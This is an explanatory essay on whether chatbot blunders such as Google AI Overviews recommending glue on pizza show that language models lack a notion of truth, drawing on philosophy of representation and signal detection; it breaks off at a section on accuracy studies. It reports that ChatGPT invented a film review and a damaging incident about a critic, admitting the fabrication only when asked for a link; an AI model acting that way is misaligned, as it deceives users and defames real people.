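# Do chatbot failures such as recommending glue on pizza show that language models have no notion of true and false?

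## The glue answer and the argument drawn from it

Google Search's AI Overviews feature places a short summary, written by a large language model (LLM), above the usual list of links. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions as an assistant. In May 2024, days after Google turned the feature on for everyone in the United States, one of these summaries included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce. People first shared the answer as a joke, and critics of the technology then began to cite it as evidence that language models have no notion of true and false.

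### The glue and rock answers

The query was "cheese not sticking to pizza". Frank Landymore's *In Deep Dish* described an overview that started sensibly, with a remark that cheese can slide off for a number of reasons and a suggestion to mix some cheese into the sauce. The next suggestion was to "add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce", for tackiness. Digital Trends took the wording from a screenshot that appeared on X on 22 May.

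The advice came from the discussion site Reddit, where a user called Fucksmith had posted it eleven years earlier, as 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* reported. (Google pays Reddit that sum each year under a data-sharing agreement.) BGR's *Maybe Google Search AI is right* (2024) printed the joke in full. Fucksmith recommended Elmer's, a brand of school glue, gave the same quantity, promised "a little unique flavor" and said any non-toxic glue would work. The overview's version was not quite verbatim, although 404 Media called it that. It kept the quantity, the tackiness and the safety condition but dropped the promise of flavour, so a comment that most readers would have laughed at read like ordinary advice from a cookery site.

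In the companion case, the question was "How many rocks should I eat?" According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, Google's overview answered that geologists recommend one rock per day. The text came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but the overview linked to a copy posted by ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac had reposted the start of the article in 2021 because the photograph showed one of its advisers, and it has since added a note welcoming its "AI visitors". In ResFrac's copy, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), scientists at UC Berkeley give the advice and suggest hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. The story ends with several Americans in hospital after trying to eat boulders.

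Users found many other errors, of different types. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* described an overview that said Andrew Johnson, the US president who died in 1875, earned university degrees between 1947 and 2012. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslim presidents the US had had. The overview named Barack Obama, based on an academic text whose title raised the idea as a question. Mitchell said the text argued against the idea, so the error was in the summary rather than the source.

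The glue answer also persisted after it was first publicized. Eva Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, cited a report from The Verge that asking how much glue to put on pizza still produced the old advice in June, now with a link to a news article about the mistake. When reporters at Fortune, her own magazine, tried similar searches, no overview appeared.

### How a language model works, and what AI Overviews adds

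A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which developers turn such a network into a product. The first is pre-training on an enormous body of material, much of it from the internet. In each step, a language model receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these steps, software can use the network to write. It picks a likely token, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage, repeating this until the answer is complete.

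Pre-training teaches a language model to predict what a person would write next. People write jokes, mistakes and lies as well as facts, so *Truthful AI* (2021), an early study of how to develop AI that does not lie, concluded that a model that imitates people well will be untruthful in the contexts where people are. The study still described the resulting systems as "somewhat" truthful by default.

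Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, outputs that a program verifies as correct.

An assistant of this kind can answer from its weights alone, without consulting a document. Researchers call its fluent, plausible but false answers hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes them to training and testing procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

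Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. A search component fetches documents that bear on the question, software places their text in the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In May 2024 a Google spokesperson would not confirm to MIT Technology Review that AI Overviews worked this way, though Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, thought it highly likely. Google's current guide for website owners confirms it. A question now passes through roughly these steps:

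1. Google's systems decide whether the query should get an overview at all.
2. The model generates related searches, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might add a search for the best herbicides.
3. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from its index of the web.
4. A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes a summary from those pages, with links to them.

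*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) places AI Overviews closer to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) than to a chatbot that answers from memory. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion users a month.

A system with this design can go wrong in retrieving sources, in writing the answer, or in both. Shah thought the system retrieved the Reddit post because it looked relevant to a query about cheese and pizza. He said relevance doesn't guarantee correctness, and "the generation part of the process doesn't question that".

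### Google's explanation

At the end of May 2024 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published Google's account, in which she acknowledged the rock and glue answers. She also wrote that "a very large number of faked screenshots" had circulated, and that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. BGR had reprinted a screenshot in which an overview about depression repeated a Reddit user's suggestion of suicide. The site later added a statement from Google that some examples were doctored or impossible to reproduce. The glue and rock answers are safer evidence for any argument, since Google admits them.

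Reid mainly argued that AI Overviews do not usually "hallucinate" as other LLM products do, because Google built them to show only information that top web results support. When they are wrong, she wrote, the system has usually misinterpreted the query, misinterpreted a nuance of language on the web, or had little good information to draw on. She attributed the rock answer to a lack of good information. Practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone writes seriously about eating rocks, so the satire was one of the few pages that matched. Google calls such a gap a "data void". She attributed the glue answer to sarcastic or trolling posts on forums, which in other cases are a good source of first-hand information. Simon Willison, a computer programmer, gave a similar diagnosis in a Washington Post column by Shira Ovide, which the Sun Journal reprinted.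 He said the query was probably uncommon, there was little online to answer it, and the system appeared to draw on a single joke.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. Reid's examples include better detection of nonsensical queries, less satire and humour in overviews, and less reliance on user-generated content where it could mislead. These mostly restrict which questions get an overview and which pages it draws on. Google's later document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), describes further protections of this kind, meant to keep overviews from appearing on searches that fall into data voids and to stop satirical material from surfacing.

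The figure in Reid's post of less than one in every seven million queries counts violations of Google's content policies, such as harmful or obscene material, and is not an error rate. Reid also says that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays key information from a web page, but she bases this on Google's own tests. Later independent measurements include Xu and colleagues' finding that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in overviews.

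Reid traced each falsehood to the page it came from. Her critics mostly accept that explanation but draw a different conclusion from it. AOL's *How Google’s malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* agreed that the feature had relied on "sources that no human would endorse" more than it had hallucinated, and treated this as the more worrying fault. A person who reads the Reddit comment knows at once that it is a joke. The model, which according to Google had the whole comment available, turned it into a recipe tip.

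### The argument from failure

The reasoning from these answers to a conclusion about language models, the *argument from failure*, has four steps:

1. The system presented an obvious falsehood as advice.
2. Anything with a general notion of true and false would have rejected that falsehood.
3. So the system has no general notion of true and false.
4. The same holds of language models generally.

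Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "obvious". If the overview had given the wrong year for a president's degree, ignorance would be enough to explain the error, because people who know what truth is often get dates wrong. But hardly anyone needs to look up whether glue belongs in food, so ignorance seems to be ruled out, and a missing grasp of truth itself starts to look like the natural explanation.

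Steps 1 and 2 together entail step 3. If having the notion guarantees that a system rejects the falsehood, a system that fails to reject it lacks the notion. Step 4 extrapolates from one product in one month of 2024 to all language models, and from a system made up of a search engine and a model to the model alone.

Few people have set out the argument in this form, but several have asserted its conclusion or something close to it. Ovide, in the column that quotes Willison, generalized from the glue answer, writing that "AI cannot tell the difference between a joke and a fact." Andrew Orlowski (2024) generalized from the single product to the whole technology, writing at the start of *Why ‘artificial intelligence’ keeps getting dumber* that the launch "exposed the fundamental flaws of generative AI".

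Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at UNSW Sydney, gave the most careful version of the argument in *How Google’s AI search overview is losing touch with reality*. He listed the answers about cats on the moon, rocks and glue, and explained them by saying that generative AI tools "don't know what is true, just what is popular". Eating rocks is so plainly a bad idea that few people bother to write against it, while many have read the Onion's article, so on his account the tool repeated the popular text. His reasoning differs slightly from the numbered steps because he uses the tools' lack of knowledge of what is true to explain the bad answers. This commits him to less than premise 2 does, since he needs it only to be the best explanation available and can allow that a system with a notion of truth might occasionally make mistakes.

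The best-known statement that language models have no notion of true and false predates the glue answer. In *chatgpt at age two*, Gary Marcus reprinted what he had told the journalist Ezra Klein on a podcast in January 2023: "These systems have no conception of truth." He said their output is true only by luck, because they repeat what other people have said and try to maximise its probability. He added that a user could not tell ChatGPT at the start of a session to say only true things and expect it to comply, because it did not really understand the request. Nathan Labenz, who describes himself as an "AI obsessive", replied the next day that this description was two generations out of date, accurate for the models of 2020 and perhaps 2021.

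Marcus returned to the dispute in November 2024 and concluded that events had proved him right. He cited a new example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a negative review of the film *Wicked*. ChatGPT made one up, then invented an embarrassing professional incident involving the critic Mark Kermode. It admitted that the review did not exist only when the user asked for a link. Marcus granted that hallucinations may have become rarer. His example is a different kind of failure from Google's two cases, because ChatGPT fabricated the Kermode story, whereas AI Overviews repeated falsehoods it found on real web pages.

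Marcus's remark to Klein also contains a second argument, which people often confuse with the first, though refuting one does not refute the other. When he says that a language model is "just auto complete", he appeals to how developers build these systems. If predicting text involves no notion of true and false, then a language model lacks one even if every answer it gives is correct. The argument from failure needs conspicuous errors, and would not apply to a model that stopped making them.

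Google's own account establishes most of premise 1. Premise 2 depends on what "a general notion of true and false" could mean, and the next section distinguishes the possible meanings. The two sections after that test the premise by examining whether a mistake shows that a notion is missing and why a model might repeat a source it could have rejected. Experiments on the internal workings of language models bear directly on step 3. How far any internal distinction between true and false extends matters for the word "general" in that step and for the extrapolation in step 4. The argument from construction is a separate route to step 4 and has its own section. The section after it considers an alternative to step 3, that a model has some notion of truth but its answers don't depend on it.

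## What "a general notion of true and false" could mean

Premise 2 of the argument from failure holds that anything with a general notion of true and false would have rejected the glue advice. Whether that is plausible depends on which ability the phrase refers to. The possibilities range from abilities so basic that a kitchen thermometer has a version of them to abilities so demanding that many developmental psychologists would say three-year-olds lack them.

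### Six senses of the phrase

Someone who writes that chatbots have no notion of true and false could be denying any of the following:

1. *Knowledge of a fact*: the system knows some particular truth, such as that glue is not food.
2. *Reliability*: most of the system's answers are true.
3. *Truth-tracking*: some internal state of the system varies with whether a statement is true, so an observer who could read that state could sort true statements from false ones.
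4. *Representation of truth*: the system also uses that state when it works out an answer, and the state can be wrong, as when it marks a false statement as true.
5. *The concept of truth*: the system grasps what it is for a statement to be true, and grasps that a belief can be false.
6. *Concern for truth*: the system chooses what to say partly with the aim of saying what is true.

A printed encyclopedia is reliable because its editors sorted true statements from false ones before printing it, though nothing in the book itself can do that sorting. A language model that learned mostly from careful writers could be reliable for the same reason, so a good quiz score does not show whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones.

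Representing something requires more than tracking it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions: an internal state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Their example is grammatical number. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might never use it. To find out, researchers remove that information and leave the rest in place. If the model then starts to write "the keys is", it had been relying on that information.

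A representation must also be capable of error. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog never gets anything wrong. Philosophers usually avoid this result by asking what the state is for. If evolution, learning or a designer gave it the function of detecting flies, then it misrepresents a bee when a bee triggers it. (The next section covers Fred Dretske's work on this problem.) A system that represents truth can therefore mark a falsehood as true, so a single error is compatible with representing truth and may even be an instance of it.

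A system could do all this without any grasp of what truth is. The usual illustration of the concept comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, whose theories of truth have theorems of the form "s is true in L if and only if p", where s names a sentence of the language L. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This is informative because the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about snow. A person who has the concept understands that whether the sentence is true depends on the colour of snow, not on what anybody thinks.

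The philosopher Donald Davidson thought it folly to try to define truth, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. He took the concept as primitive and used it to explain meaning, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. If that is right, the test of having the concept is being able to apply it. Reciting the sentence about snow proves little, since a chatbot will do it on request.

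Caring about truth is also separate from understanding it, because a speaker may know what truth is and have no interest in telling it. A later section discusses one such speaker, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

### Degrees of generality

A notion of true and false can be more or less general in at least four ways. One is topic. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine an internal state that distinguishes true from false claims about the relative size of numbers but not about the locations of cities. Another is sentence form. A system might classify "Paris is the capital of France" correctly but misclassify "Paris is not the capital of France", or the original claim when it is half of a longer sentence.

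There are also different kinds of truth. "Paris is in France" is true of the world, "seven is a prime number" is true in arithmetic, and "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true only within the stories. Philosophers dispute whether "cruelty is wrong" is true in the same sense as any of these. A system might handle one kind of truth well and have nothing that corresponds to another.

The remaining dimension, context, matters most for the glue answer. A model might reject the claim that glue belongs on pizza when asked directly, but still repeat the advice when a search component supplies a web page that contains it. Ignoring context completely would not be an improvement, because a model that never let a document change its answers would be useless for summarising documents. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, partly because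 models learn from the text they are given.

People do not have a perfectly general notion of true and false either. Millière and Buckner cite the well-documented finding that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. If "general" means that content and circumstances never affect the distinction, premise 2 is easier to defend, but humans don't meet that standard either. A later section covers experiments on how far the distinction extends in language models.

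### Four standards for a belief-like state

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein asked what researchers would have to find inside a language model before it made sense to call it a belief. To learn which of two statements a person thinks is more likely, researchers can offer her a dollar if the one she picks is true. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards for belief, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

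*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about statements where the model ought to know the answer, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". It need not be right about everything. Similarly, a person trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, and would not assume that the speaker has true beliefs about monetary policy. Accuracy matters because we ascribe beliefs to a model to explain why it performs well. If the state were usually wrong, and this did not affect the model's performance, there would be little reason to call it a belief.

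*Coherence* is consistency between related statements. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same label. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not mark both possibilities as true or both as false.

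*Uniformity* requires that the same state, read in the same way, distinguish true from false across subjects. Suppose a high value of some internal quantity accompanied true statements about cities, but a low value accompanied true statements about numbers. A researcher who knew about the reversal could decode both, but the state would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the researchers' benefit. They say a model that tracked truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

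*Use* requires that the state affect the model's output in the way a belief would. They imagine a user who is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations to move "umbrellas help keep people dry" from the true side to the false side. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the state.

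Coherence corresponds roughly to generality over sentence forms, and uniformity to generality over topics. The authors want all four standards met because a state can meet one or two and still represent something other than truth. For example, it might represent "most Westerners believe this" or "this is true and easy to verify online", both of which coincide with truth on almost any list of settled facts. Walsh's view that such tools know only what is popular suggests a similar alternative. To rule it out, researchers need statements that are popular but false, or true but unpopular.

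### Davidson on belief and the concept of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards allow a model to have something like beliefs without any concept of truth. Davidson thought that this combination was impossible. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his argument from three premises:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes, such as hoping, fearing or wanting that something is so, has beliefs.
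2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that only language users have thoughts of this kind. The premise about the concept of belief bears on truth because, according to Davidson, a believer has to understand that the world may differ from how she takes it to be, which means having a concept of objective truth. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell restates this requirement, writing that a thinking creature needs the concept of "making a mistake by the creature's own lights".

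Davidson supported this with an example about surprise, which the blog Notes from the Wired retells. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty, while someone who never had that belief is not. Davidson thought that her surprise involves noticing that what she believed differs from what turned out to be so, and that she could not notice this without some idea of belief. He also thought that only creatures that communicate acquire this idea. In his view, two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, come to see it as part of a world they share.

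Roskies replies that no single reading of "the concept of belief" supports the whole argument. On a demanding reading, having the concept means passing a false-belief task, which requires a child to recognise that another person has a mistaken belief. Most developmental psychologists think children cannot do this until they are about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so on this reading belief does not require the concept. Some researchers, using tests that rely less on speech, think infants understand false beliefs much earlier. If they are right, the concept does not require language.

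In an undemanding sense, having a notion of true and false only means registering that the world can differ from what one believed. Experiments that the psychologist Karen Wynn published in 1992 suggest that five-month-olds do this. She put one toy behind a screen, then a second, and lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or one. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Other researchers have found similar signs of surprise in nonhuman primates, which never learn to talk.

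Other philosophers are also unpersuaded. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* argues that animals can have simple thoughts, and finds no compelling case for the claim that belief requires the concept of belief. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) criticises Davidson's defence of his premises as too compressed to be convincing.

Still, the evidence against Davidson is less decisive than it may look. Roskies grants that he probably did not have the demanding concept in mind, so the evidence from three-year-olds does not refute him. The case against him rests mainly on studies of infants and animals. A defender can reply that when an infant looks at something for longer, this shows only that what the infant saw did not match what it expected. The infant may register that mismatch without thinking of its expectation as false. Roskies also mentions unpublished work in which the psychologist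 Susan Carey questions how to interpret some of the experiments.

Language models are an unusual case for this debate because they produce fluent language, but whether there is any thought behind it is disputed. Davidson discussed computers in an essay on Turing's test, the proposal that a machine can think if an interpreter cannot tell its answers from a person's. As Cavell summarises it, Davidson held that good answers are evidence that the machine has the syntax of a language right, but not that it means anything. To establish that it does mean something, an interpreter would have to observe what in their shared world causes the machine's responses, and the machine would need a history of dealing with people and things.

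If Davidson is right about belief, a system without the concept of truth has no beliefs at all. Neither its glue answer nor a correct answer about mozzarella would express a belief, so the glue answer would be no more revealing than the correct one. Only a system that already had the concept could be mistaken by its own standards.

### Belief and contact with the world

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan reaches a similar conclusion about language models from a less ambitious starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his remark that a bare model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because at bottom it only predicts sequences. He compares a person and a chatbot that both correctly answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The person can look at a map, ask somebody better informed, argue about it and change her mind. A model on its own captures only which words tend to follow which, and Shanahan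 thinks this is different from knowing where Burundi is. In his view, a belief about the world must be one that the believer can revise in light of evidence from the world. He allows that talk of belief becomes less misleading when developers connect a model to outside sources, cameras or robots.

Shanahan's reasons would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so they don't support an argument based on mistakes. They also make AI Overviews, which consults web pages, a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than a model that answers from memory, even though the glue recommendation came from a web page.

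Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, respond to such doubts by asking what philosophical theories of representation require. They question whether a system must have direct contact with something to represent it. No language model has had direct contact with a cat, but cats led people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the model, so a causal chain connects the two. The thing represented also doesn't have to be the cause. A barometer reading represents a coming storm that did not cause it, since a drop in air pressure caused both. A capable enough reader of text might also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce it, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Some models now take images as well as words.

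Goldstein and Levinstein then go through five conditions that different theories place on internal states. The states must carry information about the world, influence behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and owe their role to a process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. As evidence of matching structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 saw examples pairing shades of red with numerical colour codes and could then work out codes for shades of blue. Training is the selection process, because it favours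 weights that reduce prediction error.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider a requirement similar to Shanahan's. The philosopher Grace Helton claims that a genuine belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its answers adapt to examples and corrections in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as updating, even though the model retains nothing for the next conversation.

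They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. They think belief also requires stable dispositions to act. A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer considerably, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to their case. Representing the world also differs from representing truth. Othello-GPT has states that stand for squares on a board, and these can be right or wrong, but it does not follow that this model, or any other, has a state that stands for truth and applies to statements of every sort.

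Shanahan ties having beliefs about the world to being able to correct them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that having content is separate from being able to detect and repair a new error. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same whether it comes from a calibrated laboratory test or from a model that produces a number typical of such reports, but only the laboratory has standards and logs that would expose a mistake. AI Overviews could get fresh information from the pages it retrieved, but in the glue case it seems to have lacked an independent check on what those pages contained.

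### Five hard cases

A thermometer has an internal state that carries information about temperature, and it gives wrong readings if it is badly calibrated. It tracks a few truths, since its reading varies with whether "it is above 20 degrees" is true. But it covers only one topic and cannot take a statement as input, so it cannot separate true statements from false ones. A thermometer on the wall also doesn't use its own reading, although a heating system connected to it would.

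Suppose an owner teaches a parrot three true sentences. Everything the bird says is now true, but it would have learned three false sentences just as easily. The parrot may have excellent representations of seeds and perches, but they have no connection to its sentences. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" have something like this in mind, and showing that a model is reliable is not enough to answer them.

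A gullible juror believes a smooth witness and votes to convict an innocent man. She knows what truth is, cares about it and judges most statements well, but a confident stranger can mislead her. Nobody would infer that she has no notion of true and false. The glue answer looks similar, with a Reddit comment in place of the witness. But if another juror believed every witness, including those who contradicted each other, or accepted testimony that glue is a food, the rest of the jury might wonder what she meant by "true". Critics of language models can say that the glue answer is more like this second juror's mistakes.

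A three-year-old who fails a false-belief task has many beliefs and knows many facts. On the demanding reading, she lacks the idea that a belief can be false, but she may still refuse to eat glue. So even if a system lacked the concept of truth, that alone would not explain why it accepted an obvious falsehood.

A habitual liar is very unreliable but may lack only one thing on the list, the aim of telling the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceiver, like an honest speaker, does better with more true beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a chatbot whose answers are unstable may similarly have beliefs that differ from what it says.

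### The glue answer under each sense

Even if we treat the glue answer as the system's own considered advice, and ignore for now that a search component supplied the joke, it is evidence about only one topic in one context. The right-hand column applies premise 2 to each sense and shows whether a system with that ability would be certain to reject the advice.

| Sense | What the glue answer would show at face value | Would the ability guarantee rejection? |
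|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a fact | The system did not know that glue is not food, or did not apply what it knew | Only if the system always applies what it knows |
| Reliability | One answer was false, which is very weak evidence about the rest | No, since "mostly true" leaves room for false answers |
| Truth-tracking | The internal state was absent, was wrong about this statement, or did not affect the answer | No, since the answer may not depend on the state |
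| Representation of truth | The system had no such representation, misrepresented the advice as true, or let something else override it | No, since a representation can be wrong |
| The concept of truth | Very little, since people who have the concept also believe falsehoods | No, since grasping what truth is does not reveal which statements are true |
| Concern for truth | The system did not aim at truth, or aimed at it and missed | No, since a sincere speaker can be mistaken |

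## Whether a mistake shows that the notion is missing

If premise 2 is right, one conspicuous error shows that a model lacks a general notion of true and false. But a representation has to be capable of error, so a mistake can also be a sign that a system represents something.

### Error as a mark of representation

The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked this out in his article "Misrepresentation". Feser (2010), who rejects Dretske's theory, explains that it begins with natural signs. Spots on the face mean measles, and expanding metal means a rise in temperature, because in each case the second regularly causes the first. A natural sign cannot be false. If a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ringing is a natural sign only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. We call it a false alarm because a doorbell's function is to signal that someone has pressed the button.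 *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the same contrast between information, which is always true, and a representation, which may not be.

People give doorbells their function, but Dretske thought nature supplies functions too. Some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, which takes them away from surface water that has too much oxygen for them. If their magnetic sense has the function of indicating oxygen-free water, it misrepresents where that water is when a researcher holds a bar magnet nearby.

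The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. For example, if a mental state stands only for cats, it must count as wrong when it is triggered by crumpled paper blowing down a street.

Measuring how much information an internal state carries will not reveal errors. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms who at first reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. Her internal states still carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Neural networks can make comparable mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that has to work out whether the items in a pair are the same. When part of the network represents two different items as the same, this helps explain why its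 final answer is wrong.

Not every account of representation includes the capacity for error in its definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for representation, none of which mentions error. But Yetman denies that representation guarantees success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though it is still a map of Toronto.

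However, appealing to function does not fully solve the fly-or-bee problem, and this matters for language models. The function of the bacterium's sense may be only to indicate magnetic north, in which case the bar magnet does not fool it, because it correctly detects the magnet's north. Stich (1990) points out in *Building Belief* that if it is unclear what a state represents, it may also be unclear whether the state is wrong.

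Dretske answered by appealing to learning. Suppose an animal recognises a poisonous tree by its leaves, then learns to recognise it by its bark and later by its roots. The cues change, and the tree is the only thing the animal's alarm state indicates throughout. Feser replies that the physical facts don't rule out the state's meaning changing with the cues.

A language model might have an internal state that takes a high value for most true statements and also took a high value for the glue advice. If training gave this state the function of marking truth, the model misrepresented the advice as true. But if the state's function is to mark what a relevant web page says, there was no error, because the page did recommend glue. The glue answer alone isn't enough to tell which function the state has.

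### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of her language, from her performance, what she actually says, perhaps while tired or distracted. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" usually knows that a plural subject needs a plural verb, and would correct the sentence if she heard it on a recording. She can know the rule and still fail to apply it on one occasion, so her mistake doesn't show that she lacks it.

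Newspapers have made a mistake very similar to Google's, also with stories from The Onion. In 2009 two papers in Bangladesh, the Daily Manab Zamin and the New Nation, reported as news an Onion story in which Neil Armstrong had come to believe that his Moon landing was a hoax. Both apologised, and an editor at one of them said the staff had thought the story was true and had not checked it. In 2012 the website of the People's Daily, the newspaper of China's Communist Party, congratulated the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un on being named sexiest man alive by The Onion, and added 55 photographs. These editors obviously had a notion of true and false but failed to apply it to one story. The Bangladeshi papers' apologies would make little sense if their editors had no such notion.

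This distinction can be abused, because a defender of language models could dismiss any failure as a lapse in performance. To guard against this, researchers change the circumstances and see whether the error goes away. If a child fails a test but passes when the instructions are simpler, the instructions were probably the problem. If she fails every version, it is reasonable to think she lacks the ability.

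AI Overviews pass a weak version of this test. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, notes that the same query, made twice within seconds, can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. The accurate answers are evidence that the system has the relevant information, and so favour the defenders, only if they are more frequent than chance would explain, because a program that chose its answers at random would also be right some of the time.

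### An example from signal detection

Signal detection theory is a standard way to describe an imperfect ability to tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose a system scores every statement and accepts those above some threshold. Suppose also that true statements score 2 on average and false ones 0, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves then overlap, so some false statements score higher than some true ones.

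A common measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example the difference between two such scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the difference is positive is 0.92, so the system is a good discriminator. It still makes many mistakes, and their number depends on the threshold:

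| Threshold | Falsehoods accepted | Truths accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 1, the system accepts about one falsehood in six, although its scores contain plenty of information about which statements are true. Premise 2 would require it to accept none. Even to get down to one falsehood in a million, it would need a threshold of about 4.75, which would make it reject 99.7% of true statements.

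An error can therefore come from poor discrimination or from a low threshold. One remedy in Google's *AI Overviews*, Liz Reid's May 2024 statement, was to restrict overviews for queries where they "were not proving to be as helpful". This works like a higher threshold. Users see fewer bad answers, and probably fewer good ones, but the system is no better at telling them apart.

### How the public came to see the glue answer

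So far the example has assumed that an observer sees a typical error, but the glue answer reached the public because people picked it out and shared it. Millions of people were using the feature, and some of them were hunting for bad answers. They shared the funniest ones they found, while sensible answers went unshared. Google complained of "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results".

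Suppose a good discriminator gives one absurd answer per million queries and a poor one gives one per thousand. After ten million queries, the good system will have given about ten absurd answers. The chance that it has given at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, and for the poor system the chance is practically 100%. Learning that a system has given at least one absurd answer is therefore almost no evidence of which kind it is. Google handles about ten million searches every minute, based on the Miami Herald article's figure of more than 5 trillion a year, though only some of them produce an overview.

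A random sample is much more informative. If a researcher picks 1,000 answers at random, the chance of finding at least one absurd answer is about 0.1% for the good system and 63% for the poor one. Finding one would multiply the odds that the system is the poor one by about 630. So the answer about glue could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how somebody found it.

This reasoning doesn't show that AI Overviews was good at telling true from false in May 2024. The rate of one per million is an assumption, and nobody can work out the true rate from screenshots because they don't show how many ordinary answers people saw and ignored.

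A system can also be highly accurate without having a notion of true and false, as a printed encyclopedia is. Suppose a program finds the web page closest to a question and copies its answer unchecked. If 90% of such pages are right, the program is 90% accurate, yet it could be no better than chance at telling which of its copied answers are right (an AUROC of 0.5).

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

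Two large studies from 2026 used something closer to systematic sampling. They measured different things, and neither directly tested whether the system can tell true from false.

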